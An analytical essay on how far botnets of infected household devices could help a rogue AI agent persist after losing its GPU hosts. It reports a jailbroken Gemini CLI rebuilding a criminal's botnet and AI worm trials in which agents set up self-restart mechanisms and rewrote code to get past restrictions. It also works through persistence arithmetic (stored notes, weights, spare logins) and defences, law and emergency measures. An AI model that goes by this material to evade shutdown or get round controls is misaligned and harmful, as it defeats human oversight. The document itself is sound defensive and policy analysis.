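An agent's notes can be small enough for almost any router to store. In the Gemini case below, three text files totalling about 5 kilobytes described a whole botnet control system well enough for an AI to rebuild it. A thousand routers could each keep a copy, which would use no processing power and create no traffic until the agent retrieved it.

Encryption would stop a device's owner or an investigator from reading the copied notes, but only if the agent kept the key somewhere else. If it kept the only key on its GPU host, losing that host would make all thousand copies useless. Keeping a key on every device would avoid that problem, but anyone who examined one device carefully could then read the notes.

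Weights are much harder to store. Suppose an agent splits 600 GB of stolen weights into 1 GB pieces and puts each on a different PC. If each PC has a 50% chance of being reachable, the agent will almost certainly be unable to reach some of the pieces. Storing 15 copies of each piece on separate PCs raises the chance of recovering all 600 to about 98%, but this requires 9,000 PCs and 9,000 GB of storage. Sending that much data from one server at one gigabit per second would take 20 hours, and a cloud provider could notice the transfer. An agent that uses an open-weight model doesn't need to store weights this way.

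### A way back in

A device that relays traffic can often do other things for whoever controls it. The Hacker News reports that AVrecon, the malware behind SocksEscort, could also give its operators a command line on the router, or download and run other programs. A rogue agent with that access could use a device as a proxy for months and later use it for something else.

A weak infected device may also give an agent access to a more powerful one. Google warns that attackers using a home device as a proxy can reach other devices on the same network, so a cheap TV box might give an agent a route to a gaming PC. The same could happen in an office. Sundvall and Brunsdon recall that Infoblox had earlier found the domain of Kimwolf, another botnet, in about a quarter of its customers' networks. That means something in those networks tried to contact the botnet, but not that attackers got any further.

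This access could last for years on a neglected router, as long as the router can still reach its operator. If it gets no reply, the router can only keep trying, and each attempt to make contact gives defenders a chance to notice it. Frequent check-ins let an operator use the device sooner but create a more obvious pattern.

### The man who ran a botnet through Gemini

In spring 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal known as bandcampro used Google's Gemini to control eight infected PCs at a dental clinic. He used Gemini CLI, a tool that lets the model run commands on a computer. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* reconstructs the operation from more than 200 session logs. He typed requests in Russian, such as asking which machines were online, and Gemini wrote and ran the commands. Over the month, Gemini produced 89% of the text and he produced the rest.

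Security software had begun blocking the connections between the PCs and his control server, so he decided to move to a new set-up. He had Gemini summarise the old one, then gave it a one-line instruction to study the migration. Gemini set up a new server and fixed the errors that came up without his help.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:42 | The man tells Gemini to study the migration |
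| 12:48 | The new server is running |
| 14:20 | He returns from a break, and Gemini reports that no PCs have connected |
| 15:12 | Gemini finds that traffic is going to both the old and new servers, and tells him to shut down the old one |
| 15:22 | He does so, and Gemini confirms that all the PCs are back |

The six minutes in the report's title cover only the time it took to get the server running. The man didn't have working control of the PCs until two hours and 40 minutes after he started. He was on a break for more than half of that time, but he still needed another hour after he came back.

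Press accounts give different dates. TrendAI says its logs run from 19 March to 21 April 2026, and Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* dates the server move to 23 March. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, puts the operation in mid-2026 and says it lasted about two months, which doesn't fit the logs. Lyons (2026), in *A Russian speaker and jailbroken Gemini went on a hacking spree*, gives September 2025 to May 2026, but for the man's wider fraud campaign.

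TrendAI argues that takedowns lose much of their impact if criminals can rebuild this quickly. That's plausible, because the recoveries in earlier botnet cases depended on people setting up new servers, and an AI can clearly do some of that work. But this case didn't test the claim, because nobody had seized anything, the old server was still running, and there were only eight PCs to reconnect. Cloudflare, a company that handles connections for many websites, was also splitting the PCs' traffic between the two servers, which suggests that the PCs were still using the same route as before. If Cloudflare had closed that route, a new server alone might not have reconnected them.

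A person chose Gemini's goals and switched off the old server, so Gemini wasn't a rogue agent, either. Gemini refused his request for a program that would spread by itself to as many machines as possible, even though he had talked it out of many of its other safeguards. In another session, it used stolen passwords to find a way towards a company's private network, but the attempt failed because the session grew too long and the model lost track of what it was doing.

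All the reasoning happened on Google's servers, not on the infected PCs. Google could in principle have stopped it by cutting off the man's access, and ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google has disabled the assets of other groups that misused Gemini. But Lyons reports that this man used 73 access keys, most of them probably stolen, so cancelling one would have achieved little. To stop him, Google would have needed to recognise that the same person was behind all 73, or to detect the misuse whichever key he used.

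### Would renting a proxy do just as well?

An agent can get much of this concealment by renting proxies, without infecting any devices itself. The Hacker News reports that in December 2025, SocksEscort advertised 30 proxies for $15 a month and 5,000 for $200, or four cents each. An agent that can afford a GPU host could easily afford these prices, and customers could pay anonymously in cryptocurrency.

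An agent's traffic reaches a website from the same kind of household address whether the agent rents the connection or hijacked the device itself. The best evidence for concealment is mostly about rented connections. IPIDEA and NetNut were commercial services, so the hundreds of groups Google saw using them probably hadn't infected most of the devices. The British NCSC likewise describes Chinese hacking groups moving to networks that other organisations build and maintain for them.

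Somebody still has to provide the devices, often by infecting them. Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* covers 53 million proxy addresses that the security company observed between January and March 2026. About 20% of them were also contacting sinkholes, which are servers that defenders run to catch traffic from malware. The true share of infected devices could be higher, since Bitsight's sinkholes can't catch every kind of malware. It could also be lower, since the infected device may have been a different one at the same address. Some owners join willingly, in exchange for payment or a free app.

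Renting from a proxy company is risky for an agent that wants to stay hidden. The company can close the agent's account, and it may keep records of payments and of the sites its customers visit, which police can seize. Renting from several companies may not help much, because they often sell the same devices. IPIDEA had 13 brands, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red*, and Google says many popular services were reselling NetNut's network under their own names. An agent with accounts at five services that share a network could lose all five in one takedown.

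But running a botnet takes constant work and gives defenders a control system to find. An agent that has money and only wants concealment would usually do better to rent proxies, as most attackers already seem to. Infecting devices makes more sense if the agent can't pay, or if it wants something proxy companies don't sell, such as the passwords on a particular computer, storage for its notes, or a way to restart after its account is gone.

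## Can infected devices keep an agent alive when its strong machines are lost?

Infected routers and TV boxes can't run an agent's model, so the agent stops working once it loses every machine that can. But the infected devices can still store its notes and logins, and run simple programs that might get it a new GPU host. If one of those programs succeeds, the agent can start running again.

### A few machines reason for many

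In a mixed arrangement, a few GPU hosts run the model for a much larger number of weak devices, which run only the harness. Each device's harness sends requests to a GPU host and carries out the steps the model chooses.

The agent can then act from thousands of places without needing thousands of capable machines. Losing a router barely affects it, because other routers can do the same job. But losing one of three GPU hosts slows the whole agent down, and losing all three stops it everywhere at once.

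### The worm experiment

The most detailed test of this arrangement is in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 paper by researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. It describes a worm driven by an open-weight model from 2025, which the researchers used without extra training. The model fits on one data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory.

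The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. Five of them stood in for machines with GPUs. The researchers ran 15 seven-day trials and did not direct the worm after starting it.

| Result | Average per trial |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Hosts the worm took full control of | 23.1 |
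| Hosts that ran a copy of the worm | 20.4 |
| Generations of copies | 5.1 (the longest chains reached 7) |

The researchers say the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches the share of identified vulnerabilities that the worm exploited.

Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control of a host succeeded. The worm made up for this by having many copies, so when one copy failed to take a host, another would try later. It took control of one host only once in 54 attempts across all the trials. An agent with many infected machines can tolerate frequent failures, as long as something is still running its model.

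The weak devices in the network included a simulated printer, camera, smart-home gateway and industrial sensor. Over the 15 trials, the worm took control of the camera 10 times and of each of the others 13 or 14 times. This suggests an agent could take over small devices even if its model doesn't fit on them. But these were virtual machines, and a real camera might not have enough memory for the worm's harness.

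The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every host had at least one vulnerability, none ran security software, and every host could reach every other. Infected devices in different homes usually can't reach each other so easily. The researchers deliberately left out features that would hide the worm, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats the results as better evidence that the worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly.

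The worm also spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Defenders would have had much longer to respond than with an ordinary worm, although faster models would shorten that time.

People built this worm and told it to spread, so it wasn't a rogue agent. Air and colleagues treat the deliberate release of a worm as a separate threat from an agent that copies itself on its own initiative. The experiment still helps us judge what a rogue agent could do with the same tools.

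In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had concluded that AI systems had shown persistence only in certain laboratory settings, and that a large gap remained between those demonstrations and robust persistence. The worm experiment narrows that gap for spreading through a network, but much less for surviving a response, because the trials had no defenders trying to remove the worm.

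### Does removing hosts stop the worm?

The researchers claim that "disabling any subset of compromised hosts does not neutralize the worm". They reason that the surviving copies would keep working, send their requests to other GPU hosts and reinfect the cleaned machines.

The claim is false as written, because the remaining copies cannot reason if defenders disable every GPU host. In this network, the worm could have controlled all 28 other hosts and still been unable to plan its next step.

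A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. The results for individual hosts imply that the worm took over an average of between three and four of the five GPU-designated hosts per trial. Suppose it has infected 20 hosts, four of which have GPUs. Defenders removing infected hosts at random would have to remove most of the 20 before they were likely to have caught all four with GPUs.

| Hosts removed at random, out of 20 | Chance that all four GPU hosts are among them |
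|---|---|
| 10 | 4% |
| 15 | 28% |
| 17 | 49% |
| 19 | 80% |

Defenders who look specifically for GPU hosts need to remove only four machines. They could look for these hosts by tracing the weak devices' requests, which all lead to them, or by checking for heavy processor use. The worm is therefore resilient to a clean-up that removes whichever machines defenders happen to find, but not to one that targets the GPU hosts.

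The researchers inferred their claim from the worm's design and did not test it by removing GPU hosts. The main trials couldn't have tested it properly, because the five hosts designated as GPU machines had no physical GPUs. All 15 trials instead ran the worm's reasoning on one shared pool of 30 processors outside the network.

Each copy of the worm passed its requests to the copy that had created it, and so on back to the machine where the trial had started. Only that machine contacted the pool, so disabling it should have cut every copy off from the pool.

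The researchers used this arrangement because they had too few processors to give every trial its own GPU hosts. They meant the pool to represent machines that the worm had infected earlier, and the design lets copies of the worm switch between GPU hosts. Still, the trials provide no evidence that the worm can survive losing the GPU hosts it relies on for reasoning.

The trials show that a worm like this needs few strong machines. The pool averaged two processors per trial, which could answer about ten requests at once and supported about 20 copies by the end. A rogue agent with thousands of devices would need more processors if all the devices were busy, but most could sit idle until the agent had a use for them.

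In a smaller test, the researchers gave the five hosts real GPUs and checked whether the worm could set up its model on them. With administrator logins supplied by the researchers, it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). It launched an ordinary copy, without its own model, in 30 of the 32.

In these tests, copies that failed to set up a model could fall back on the shared pool. An agent that had lost all its GPU hosts would have no such fallback, and no running model to sort out installation problems as the worm's model did.

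The closest thing to a removal test happened by accident. In one run, the researchers mistakenly packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm, which found them and spread very quickly. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one, which spread through the network again. They left this run out of their main results.

The accident is good evidence that a single missed copy with working passwords and access to a model can undo a clean-up. But the researchers don't report switching off the pool, so the surviving copy could presumably still reason.

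*Compositional Threat Analysis* makes the more careful claim that a sufficiently distributed worm may keep running after defenders remove the original attacker or the first service it used. That could well be true of a worm with working GPU hosts in several organisations. But it would depend on how many GPU hosts the worm had and whether defenders could find them, and infecting more cameras wouldn't change either.

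### How much of the time would the agent be active?

Suppose an agent uses one GPU host at a time. Let *L* be how long a host lasts before defenders remove it, on average, and *R* how long the agent takes to replace it. The agent is then active for this share of the time:

*L* ÷ (*L* + *R*)

| Host lasts (*L*) | Replacement takes (*R*) | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 87.5% |
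| 7 days | 7 days | 50% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% |
| 1 day | 7 days | 12.5% |
| 6 hours | 1 day | 20% |
| 6 hours | 7 days | 3% |

Infected devices help the agent by shortening *R*, the time needed to replace a lost GPU host. They store its notes and logins, so it doesn't have to start from nothing, and one of them may have access to a network that contains a suitable machine. Defenders can use detection to shorten *L*, the time a GPU host survives. Only the ratio of *L* to *R* matters, so halving *L* has the same effect as doubling *R*.

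If infected devices cut the time to replace a lost host from seven days to one, an agent whose hosts last a week is active 87.5% of the time instead of 50%. If defenders find each host within six hours, the same cut raises the agent's active time from 3% to 20%. That is a large increase, but the agent is still stopped most of the time.

Real values for *L* and *R* are hard to find. OpenAI began stopping the agents responsible for the leak at Hugging Face a little over eight days after it was first confirmed, which gives a rough idea of *L* when detection goes badly. In the worm trials, the worm took over three or four GPU-designated hosts in seven days, or about one every two days, which gives a rough idea of *R*. With those numbers, an agent would be active 80% of the time.

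That estimate is probably too high for an agent that has lost everything. The worm had a working model throughout, and it was on a small network where every host was meant to be vulnerable and about one in seven counted as a GPU host. Without a model, the agent's leftover programs might take months to find a replacement, or never find one.

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a conceptual paper about agents that earn money and pay for their own machines, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that such an agent can persist once it creates new copies faster than defenders take them down. An agent that depends on one host or account has not reached this stage, because losing that host or account stops it however much money it has.

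For a mixed arrangement, their condition has to hold for GPU hosts specifically. An agent that gains a thousand cameras a day and loses ten is growing very fast by their measure. But if it also loses one GPU host a week and takes a month to replace each one, it will soon have no GPU hosts left to run its model.

Suppose an agent has two GPU hosts that fail independently and are each available half the time. At least one will be running 75% of the time. The agent can also use the running host to work on replacing the other, so *R* is likely to be shorter than it would be after losing both. A spare GPU host in a different organisation therefore probably helps an agent survive more than a very large number of routers would.

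The formula also assumes that the agent always finds a replacement host eventually. Suppose instead that each time it loses its only host, it has a 50% chance of never finding another. It would then have two active periods on average, or 14 days of activity if each lasts a week. If infected devices reduced that chance to 20%, it would average five active periods, or 35 days. Infected devices could therefore more than double the agent's total activity without making any replacement faster.

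### Closing accounts, cleaning devices, or both

An agent might run an open-weight model on rented GPU hosts and also infect 10,000 routers and TV boxes. The devices would hold its notes, some logins and a few simple programs, but none of them could run the model.

| What defenders do | What the agent still has | Immediate result | What could happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the cloud accounts | Notes, logins and simple programs on the devices | Paused | It returns if the programs can start the model on a new GPU host |
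| Clean the devices | GPU hosts with the model running | Weakened | It infects more devices or carries on without them |
| Both | Only what defenders missed | Gone if they missed nothing, otherwise paused | A missed backup, login or device could restart it |
| Neither | Everything | Fully active | It can add machines and prepare for a later shutdown |

Closing the accounts would only weaken the agent if even one of its devices was a gaming PC able to run a smaller model.

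Cleaning the infected devices removes the agent's cover and backups but leaves its reasoning intact, and may not slow it much in the short term. The benefit comes later, when a provider closes the cloud accounts and no infected devices are left to restart the agent.

The order in which defenders clean infected devices and stop the GPU hosts matters. If they clean devices while the model is still running, the agent can respond by infecting more. If they stop the GPU hosts first, new infections may stop too, unless a leftover program can spread by itself. Without new infections, the number of infected devices would keep falling instead of leveling off.

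Defenders could prevent infected devices from helping to restart the agent by cutting them off from their command servers, even before cleaning them all. But to destroy the agent's notes, defenders would need to clean nearly every device. Cleaning 99% of 10,000 devices leaves 100, and any one of those could hold a complete copy.

People can also easily mistake a paused agent for one that has been eliminated. Reid and colleagues warn that copies an organisation believes it has decommissioned could persist as a "shadow population" that nobody oversees.

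### What would the agent need to come back?

To return, an agent with no running model needs a copy of the weights, software that can act without the model, and a new GPU host. If the chances of having these are independent and equal 99%, 50% and 20%, the chance of a return is about 10%. A thousand extra routers might make some of the software more likely to survive, but they won't help much if the agent can't get a GPU host.

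The weights can come from a surviving backup or, for an open-weight model, a public download. For the restarted copy to continue the agent's work, the notes must also survive.

The software has to work without the model's help. Programs that restart other programs are common, and in two of the worm trials the agents set up something similar, without being told to, to restart a copy after somebody stopped it. The researchers removed these mechanisms when they appeared. The trials show that an agent may prepare for a shutdown while it is still running, but restarting the harness achieves little if no GPU host answers its requests.

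In several worm trials, agents also rewrote parts of their own code to get around restrictions the researchers had built into it. A leftover program can't adapt like that, so defenders may stop it permanently by changing a password or blocking an address during a pause.

Getting a new GPU host is probably the hardest part. Many suitable machines exist. The worm researchers estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most with at least 80 GB of memory, though this may be too high because they based it partly on Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which includes other equipment. But most of these GPUs belong to companies with security staff, and a leftover program would have to get access to one and start the model on it. Even with a working model and administrator logins, the worm failed to start the model on a new host almost a third of the time.

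The agent could improve its chances by preparing replacements before it loses its last host. Suppose it has saved logins to ten suitable machines, and each login independently has a 10% chance of failing in any week. The chance that at least one still works falls over time.

| Time since the model stopped | Chance that at least one login works |
|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 99% |
| 26 weeks | 49% |
| 52 weeks | 4% |

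The agent can replace logins as they fail while the model is running, but not during a pause, so a longer pause helps the defenders. A well-prepared agent is most likely to return soon after it stops, when providers and other victims are also most likely to be watching for it. The devices may stay infected long after the logins stop working. Conficker's machines kept trying to contact their operators for years, but a device that is still infected after five years may have nothing useful left to connect to.

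Somebody else could also restart the agent. People rebuilt the botnets that recovered from takedowns, and a criminal who found an agent's notes might decide the agent was worth running again. Another AI agent might do the same, since OpenAI's agents have already used keys that earlier ones left in storage. In either case, the agent's own leftover software might not matter.

### Open-weight models and stolen ones

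Infected devices are most useful for bringing back an agent that runs on an open-weight model. Defenders can't withdraw the model from the public, so they have to concentrate on the agent's notes, logins and supply of GPU hosts.

An agent that uses a company's private model without having copied the weights is in a much weaker position. OpenAI says a model available only inside the company was the main driver of the Hugging Face incident. According to Fortune, OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted that model and cut off researchers' access. Even if the agents had left programs running on other companies' machines, those programs couldn't have used the model once OpenAI shut down every version of it.

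If an agent has stolen the weights of a leading private model, the model's developer can't switch off the stolen copy. But the agent has to protect a very large file that it can't download again. Household devices are a poor place to store it, since keeping 600 GB of weights reliably available could take thousands of PCs. A backup in an ordinary online storage account would be much simpler. If defenders didn't know about the account, the weights could survive even after every infected device was cleaned.

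A larger model would also make replacement slower, because a cluster of expensive servers is harder to replace than one machine with a single GPU. As an illustration, suppose GPU hosts last seven days in either case. An agent that runs a small open-weight model and needs two days to find a new host would be active 78% of the time. An agent that runs a stolen model on several linked servers and needs 30 days to find new ones would be active only 19% of the time.

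An agent could avoid some of these problems by switching models. Air and colleagues point out that a capable system could replace its model with another, or use distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. An agent built on stolen weights could leave instructions for an open-weight model to take over if the agent lost its servers, and infected devices could easily store those instructions.

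The replacement would probably be less capable, and it might misunderstand the notes or refuse to follow them. It might also pursue different goals, in which case people could disagree about whether the original agent had survived. That question may not matter much to defenders, because the replacement would still have the infected devices and stolen logins.

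## Would securing household devices make a rogue agent easier to stop?

Owners have little reason to clean their infected devices. Governments could instead make someone financially liable for insecure devices or keep those devices off the market. Either policy would leave a rogue agent with fewer devices to use, though it might be able to replace them with other resources.

### Should the owner pay?

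Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a broad form of liability in *d/acc* (2025), an essay in favour of technologies that help defence more than attack. The owner or operator of equipment would be liable if an AI took it over, for example by hacking it, and used it to do something catastrophically harmful. He argued this would give people everywhere an incentive to secure the world's infrastructure.

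Buterin's first choice was to hold the users of AI systems liable, since they decide what the systems do. But he conceded that a user might be anonymous or unable to pay for a catastrophe, so he looked for other people who were more likely to have money. A rogue agent has no authorised user, so finding someone else to hold liable is more pressing.

Suppose a rogue agent does $1 billion of damage using a million infected devices, and courts divide the bill equally among the owners. Each owes $1,000, which may be less than it costs to sue them. If the damage is $1 trillion, each owes $1 million, which most households can't pay.

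The risk is also too remote to affect what people buy. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such an attack each year, and a 1% chance that the agent would use a particular household's device. A $1,000 bill then has an expected cost of 10 cents a year. Even if a family could lose everything it owned, say $100,000, the expected cost would be only $10 a year.

Making owners liable for infected devices won't lead them to buy safer ones if they can't tell which devices are safe. People who bought XCPE's TV boxes could hardly have checked beforehand for the malware installed at the factory. Owners who feared a lawsuit might also throw an infected device away without reporting it, which would destroy evidence. Home insurers could help by charging less for routers that still get security updates, but they would need an inexpensive way to check which routers qualify.

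The proposal makes more sense for companies that own GPU hosts. They usually have money and security staff, and they can see what their machines are doing. Each of their machines also contributes far more to the harm than a router does.

### A pause that spares household devices

Buterin also suggested a "soft pause" for emergencies, which would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. New industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The same approval would cover every machine, so the bodies couldn't exempt a favoured customer.

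He left out consumer hardware because he didn't want kill switches in people's laptops. Infected routers and gaming PCs would therefore keep running through the pause. An agent that lost its GPU hosts might switch to a smaller model on a gaming PC, or its notes might survive on other devices until the pause ended.

The agent might not have to wait. If the pause missed 1% of the 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs that the worm researchers estimated, at least 150,000 would still be running. Hardware built before the scheme began wouldn't have the chip.

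These gaps matter less for Buterin's purpose, which was to slow down a runaway superintelligence. A superintelligence would presumably need far more computing power than an agent with one GPU host. He also called the pause and liability stopgaps, because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

### Makers, sellers and internet providers

A manufacturer can fix a flaw in every device of the same model with one update, whereas owners have to act one by one. The manufacturer is also more likely than an owner to notice the cost of liability. In the earlier example, a company that made a million devices would face an expected cost of $100,000 a year.

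That is still only 10 cents per device, so the company might accept the risk. Liability for the ordinary crimes that botnets enable every day would probably give manufacturers a stronger reason to act than liability for a rare catastrophe. But some manufacturers are in countries where victims would struggle to sue them, and some are responsible for the malware themselves.

Retailers are easier to reach and can quickly stop selling a dangerous device. Online marketplaces are harder to deal with because they often list other sellers' products. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* reports that Which?, a British consumer group, wants the UK's device-security law to cover these marketplaces too.

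Internet providers could warn customers about infections and block known command servers. But a provider that had to pay for all the harm its customers' devices caused might monitor everyone closely, or disconnect people on weak evidence. Buterin prefers liability close to the user partly because it gives companies less reason to respond with surveillance and identity checks. Making providers liable only if they ignored a specific warning would avoid much of this problem.

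### What does the law already require?

| Place | Main requirement | Applies from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting | 11 September 2026 | Any duty to fix products that are no longer supported |
| EU | New products must meet security standards | 11 December 2027 | Most devices already in homes |
| UK | No easily guessed default passwords, plus published details of updates and how to report flaws | 29 April 2024 | Most laptops and desktops |
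| US | No approval for new models of foreign-made home routers, with some exemptions | 23 March 2026 | Routers people already own and models already approved |

The EU rules come from the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* web page, a manufacturer must now send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The manufacturer sends both to one national response team, which normally shares them with teams in the other EU countries where the product is available. This could speed up botnet clean-ups, which often stall when they cross national borders.

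The Act does less for old routers. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, citing Commission guidance from July 2026, explains that a manufacturer still has a duty to report after it stops supporting a product, but no longer has a duty to handle vulnerabilities. A manufacturer might therefore have to tell the authorities that criminals are hijacking its ten-year-old router without having to release a patch. It also doesn't have to search its old products for flaws.

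NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes a longer duty, with manufacturers responsible for handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's operational life. Addleshaw Goddard's account is probably more reliable because it draws on the Commission's more detailed guidance.

The Act's main obligations begin on 11 December 2027, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*. Springlex's *Article 19 Obligations of importers* says that importers may then sell only products that meet the security requirements, and must first make sure that the manufacturer has assessed each product. This would give European authorities a company they can act against when the manufacturer is abroad. But an importer that only checks the paperwork could still miss hidden malware.

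The government's *Regulations* guide lists the UK's three basic requirements. Manufacturers can't use universal or easily guessed default passwords, and they must publish both a way to report security problems and the minimum period for which they will provide updates. The official text, *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), doesn't set a length for that period. The consumer group Which? wants the law to set minimum periods for different kinds of product.

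Companies that break the UK rules risk fines of up to £10 million or 4% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to *New product security regime for smart devices*. But none of the three requirements directly addresses malware that the manufacturer installed. The rules also exempt laptops and desktops, the household machines most able to run an agent's model. The UK rules could therefore deny an agent some relays and storage for its notes, but almost none of its potential computing power.

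The American rule instead restricts home routers by where they are made, regardless of how well they are designed. In March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) stopped approving new models of foreign-made home routers, unless the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security grants an exemption. The law firm Wiley points out in *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Consumer Grade Routers to Covered List* that the rule covers every foreign country, including American allies. The rule doesn't cover TV boxes.

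People can keep using their existing routers, and shops can keep selling models the FCC has already approved. Wiley says the rule generally prohibits changes to approved routers, but a waiver allows critical software updates. Without that waiver, the rule could have made routers already in people's homes less secure.

New devices replace old ones slowly. If households replaced a fifth of their remaining insecure routers each year, about half would still be in use after three years and 11% after ten.

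### What would an agent lose?

An agent would lose very little computing power if every router and TV box became secure. It would lose relays, but it may need only a few dozen. If better security shrank a botnet from 500,000 devices to 50,000, the agent would still have far more than enough.

Securing household devices would also leave the agent fewer ways to recover after a shutdown. Suppose each infected device independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to reach a machine that could become a new GPU host.

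| Infected devices | Average number with a way back | Chance that at least one has a way back |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 50 | Almost 100% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 500 | 0.05 | 5% |

Securing the first 90% of devices makes almost no difference here, but securing 90% of the rest makes a large difference. A modest improvement in household security might therefore stop a small botnet from restarting an agent, but not a large one.

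Some devices are also more useful to an agent than others. Securing a few thousand gaming PCs, or office networks with powerful machines, could do more to prevent a restart than securing a million cameras. Cameras are still worth securing if they share a network with one of those machines.

The devices in a botnet often share the same flaw, which helps defenders. If 80% of them are one model of router, an automatic update from its manufacturer could remove most of the botnet at once. But if the manufacturer can change the software on a million routers, an agent that took over its update system could infect all of them. Manufacturers therefore need to protect these systems much better than they protect any single router.

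### Where would the agent go instead?

An agent that couldn't infect household devices could rent proxies, as most attackers already seem to do. It could also break into office computers or use stolen cloud accounts.

Infected devices supply many of these proxies, so better device security would probably raise proxy prices. But even at ten times what SocksEscort charged, 30 proxies would cost only $150 a month.

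But unlike a neglected router, each alternative has somebody responsible for it, which is a risk for the agent. A proxy company can close the agent's account, an office may have staff who notice strange traffic, and a cloud provider can check identities and shut down machines. Securing household devices could therefore make an agent easier to stop even if it replaced every device it lost, because it would depend more on resources that somebody can take away.

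Securing household devices would help less if agents could move to machines that nobody monitors. An agent that moves from an infected TV box to an unmonitored office server loses little and may gain a better computer. If governments secured homes but ignored small businesses, they could push agents towards machines that serve the agents better.

Securing some household devices also helps more when defenders find GPU hosts quickly. Suppose losing infected devices increases the time an agent takes to replace a GPU host from one day to three. If each host lasts a week, the share of time the agent is active falls by a fifth, from 87.5% to 70%. If each host lasts six hours, it falls by more than half, from 20% to about 8%.

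Securing devices is worthwhile even if rogue agents never become common. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that defences which stopped a hostile superintelligence would work whether it was acting alone or for a criminal, a government or an AI company. Similarly, a secure router is just as useful against people who run ordinary botnets.

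### What if defenders can't remove it piece by piece?

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by RAND, an American research organisation, about an agent that had already spread too far for ordinary clean-up. In four two-hour sessions, participants played senior American officials. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through systems around the world.

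Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively at that point. They said the US government was poorly equipped to shut down infected machines, and they wanted a way to switch off particular systems without switching off everything. They also wanted backups for essential services and a private channel to coordinate a response with China.

They struggled most to work out who was responsible. An attack by China might call for military preparations, whereas a rogue agent might call for rapid cooperation with China, and doing both would be very hard. They therefore valued measures that would help in either case, including strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

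Some participants suggested asking the public to destroy dangerous devices. Others objected that people might destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery. A government that told everyone to unplug their routers would face the same problem, because many people would lose the internet connection they relied on for further instructions.

The exercise shows what kinds of preparation officials might want, but it can't show how hard a rogue agent would be to remove, because in the scenario the agent had already spread worldwide. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

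*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. It considers only an agent that is spreading globally and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

One option was to detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. The pulses could also destroy power grids, and other countries might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war.

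The pulses could also destroy many home routers while leaving some of the agent's GPU hosts working. Buildings weaken the pulses, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Devices attached to long cables are more vulnerable.

The US government could also try to shut down the internet by disabling the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its main servers are American. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups might keep working for about a day, and an agent could store the numerical addresses it needed. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and many private connections.

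A successful internet shutdown would separate the agent's infected devices from its GPU hosts. The devices would stop receiving instructions, but the model could keep running wherever it had power. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown could contain a rogue AI without eradicating it, and people would have to hunt for the remaining copies without using the internet. Any infected devices they missed could reconnect when the internet came back.

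Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are more promising, though still very speculative. One kind would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue agent needed. Another would find the agent and remove it. People could lose control of either kind, and the restrictions needed to keep a tool safe might also make it too weak to stop the agent.

Defenders would have an important advantage because they could run their tools in whole data centres, while the rogue agent might have to "scrounge for resources among disparate devices". This advantage would be especially large against an agent that had infected many household devices but controlled few GPU hosts.

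Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be a reliable solution, and recommends preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries beforehand. He excluded local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, because he wanted options with global reach. Local measures would be the obvious first step against an agent with thousands of infected routers but only a handful of GPU hosts.
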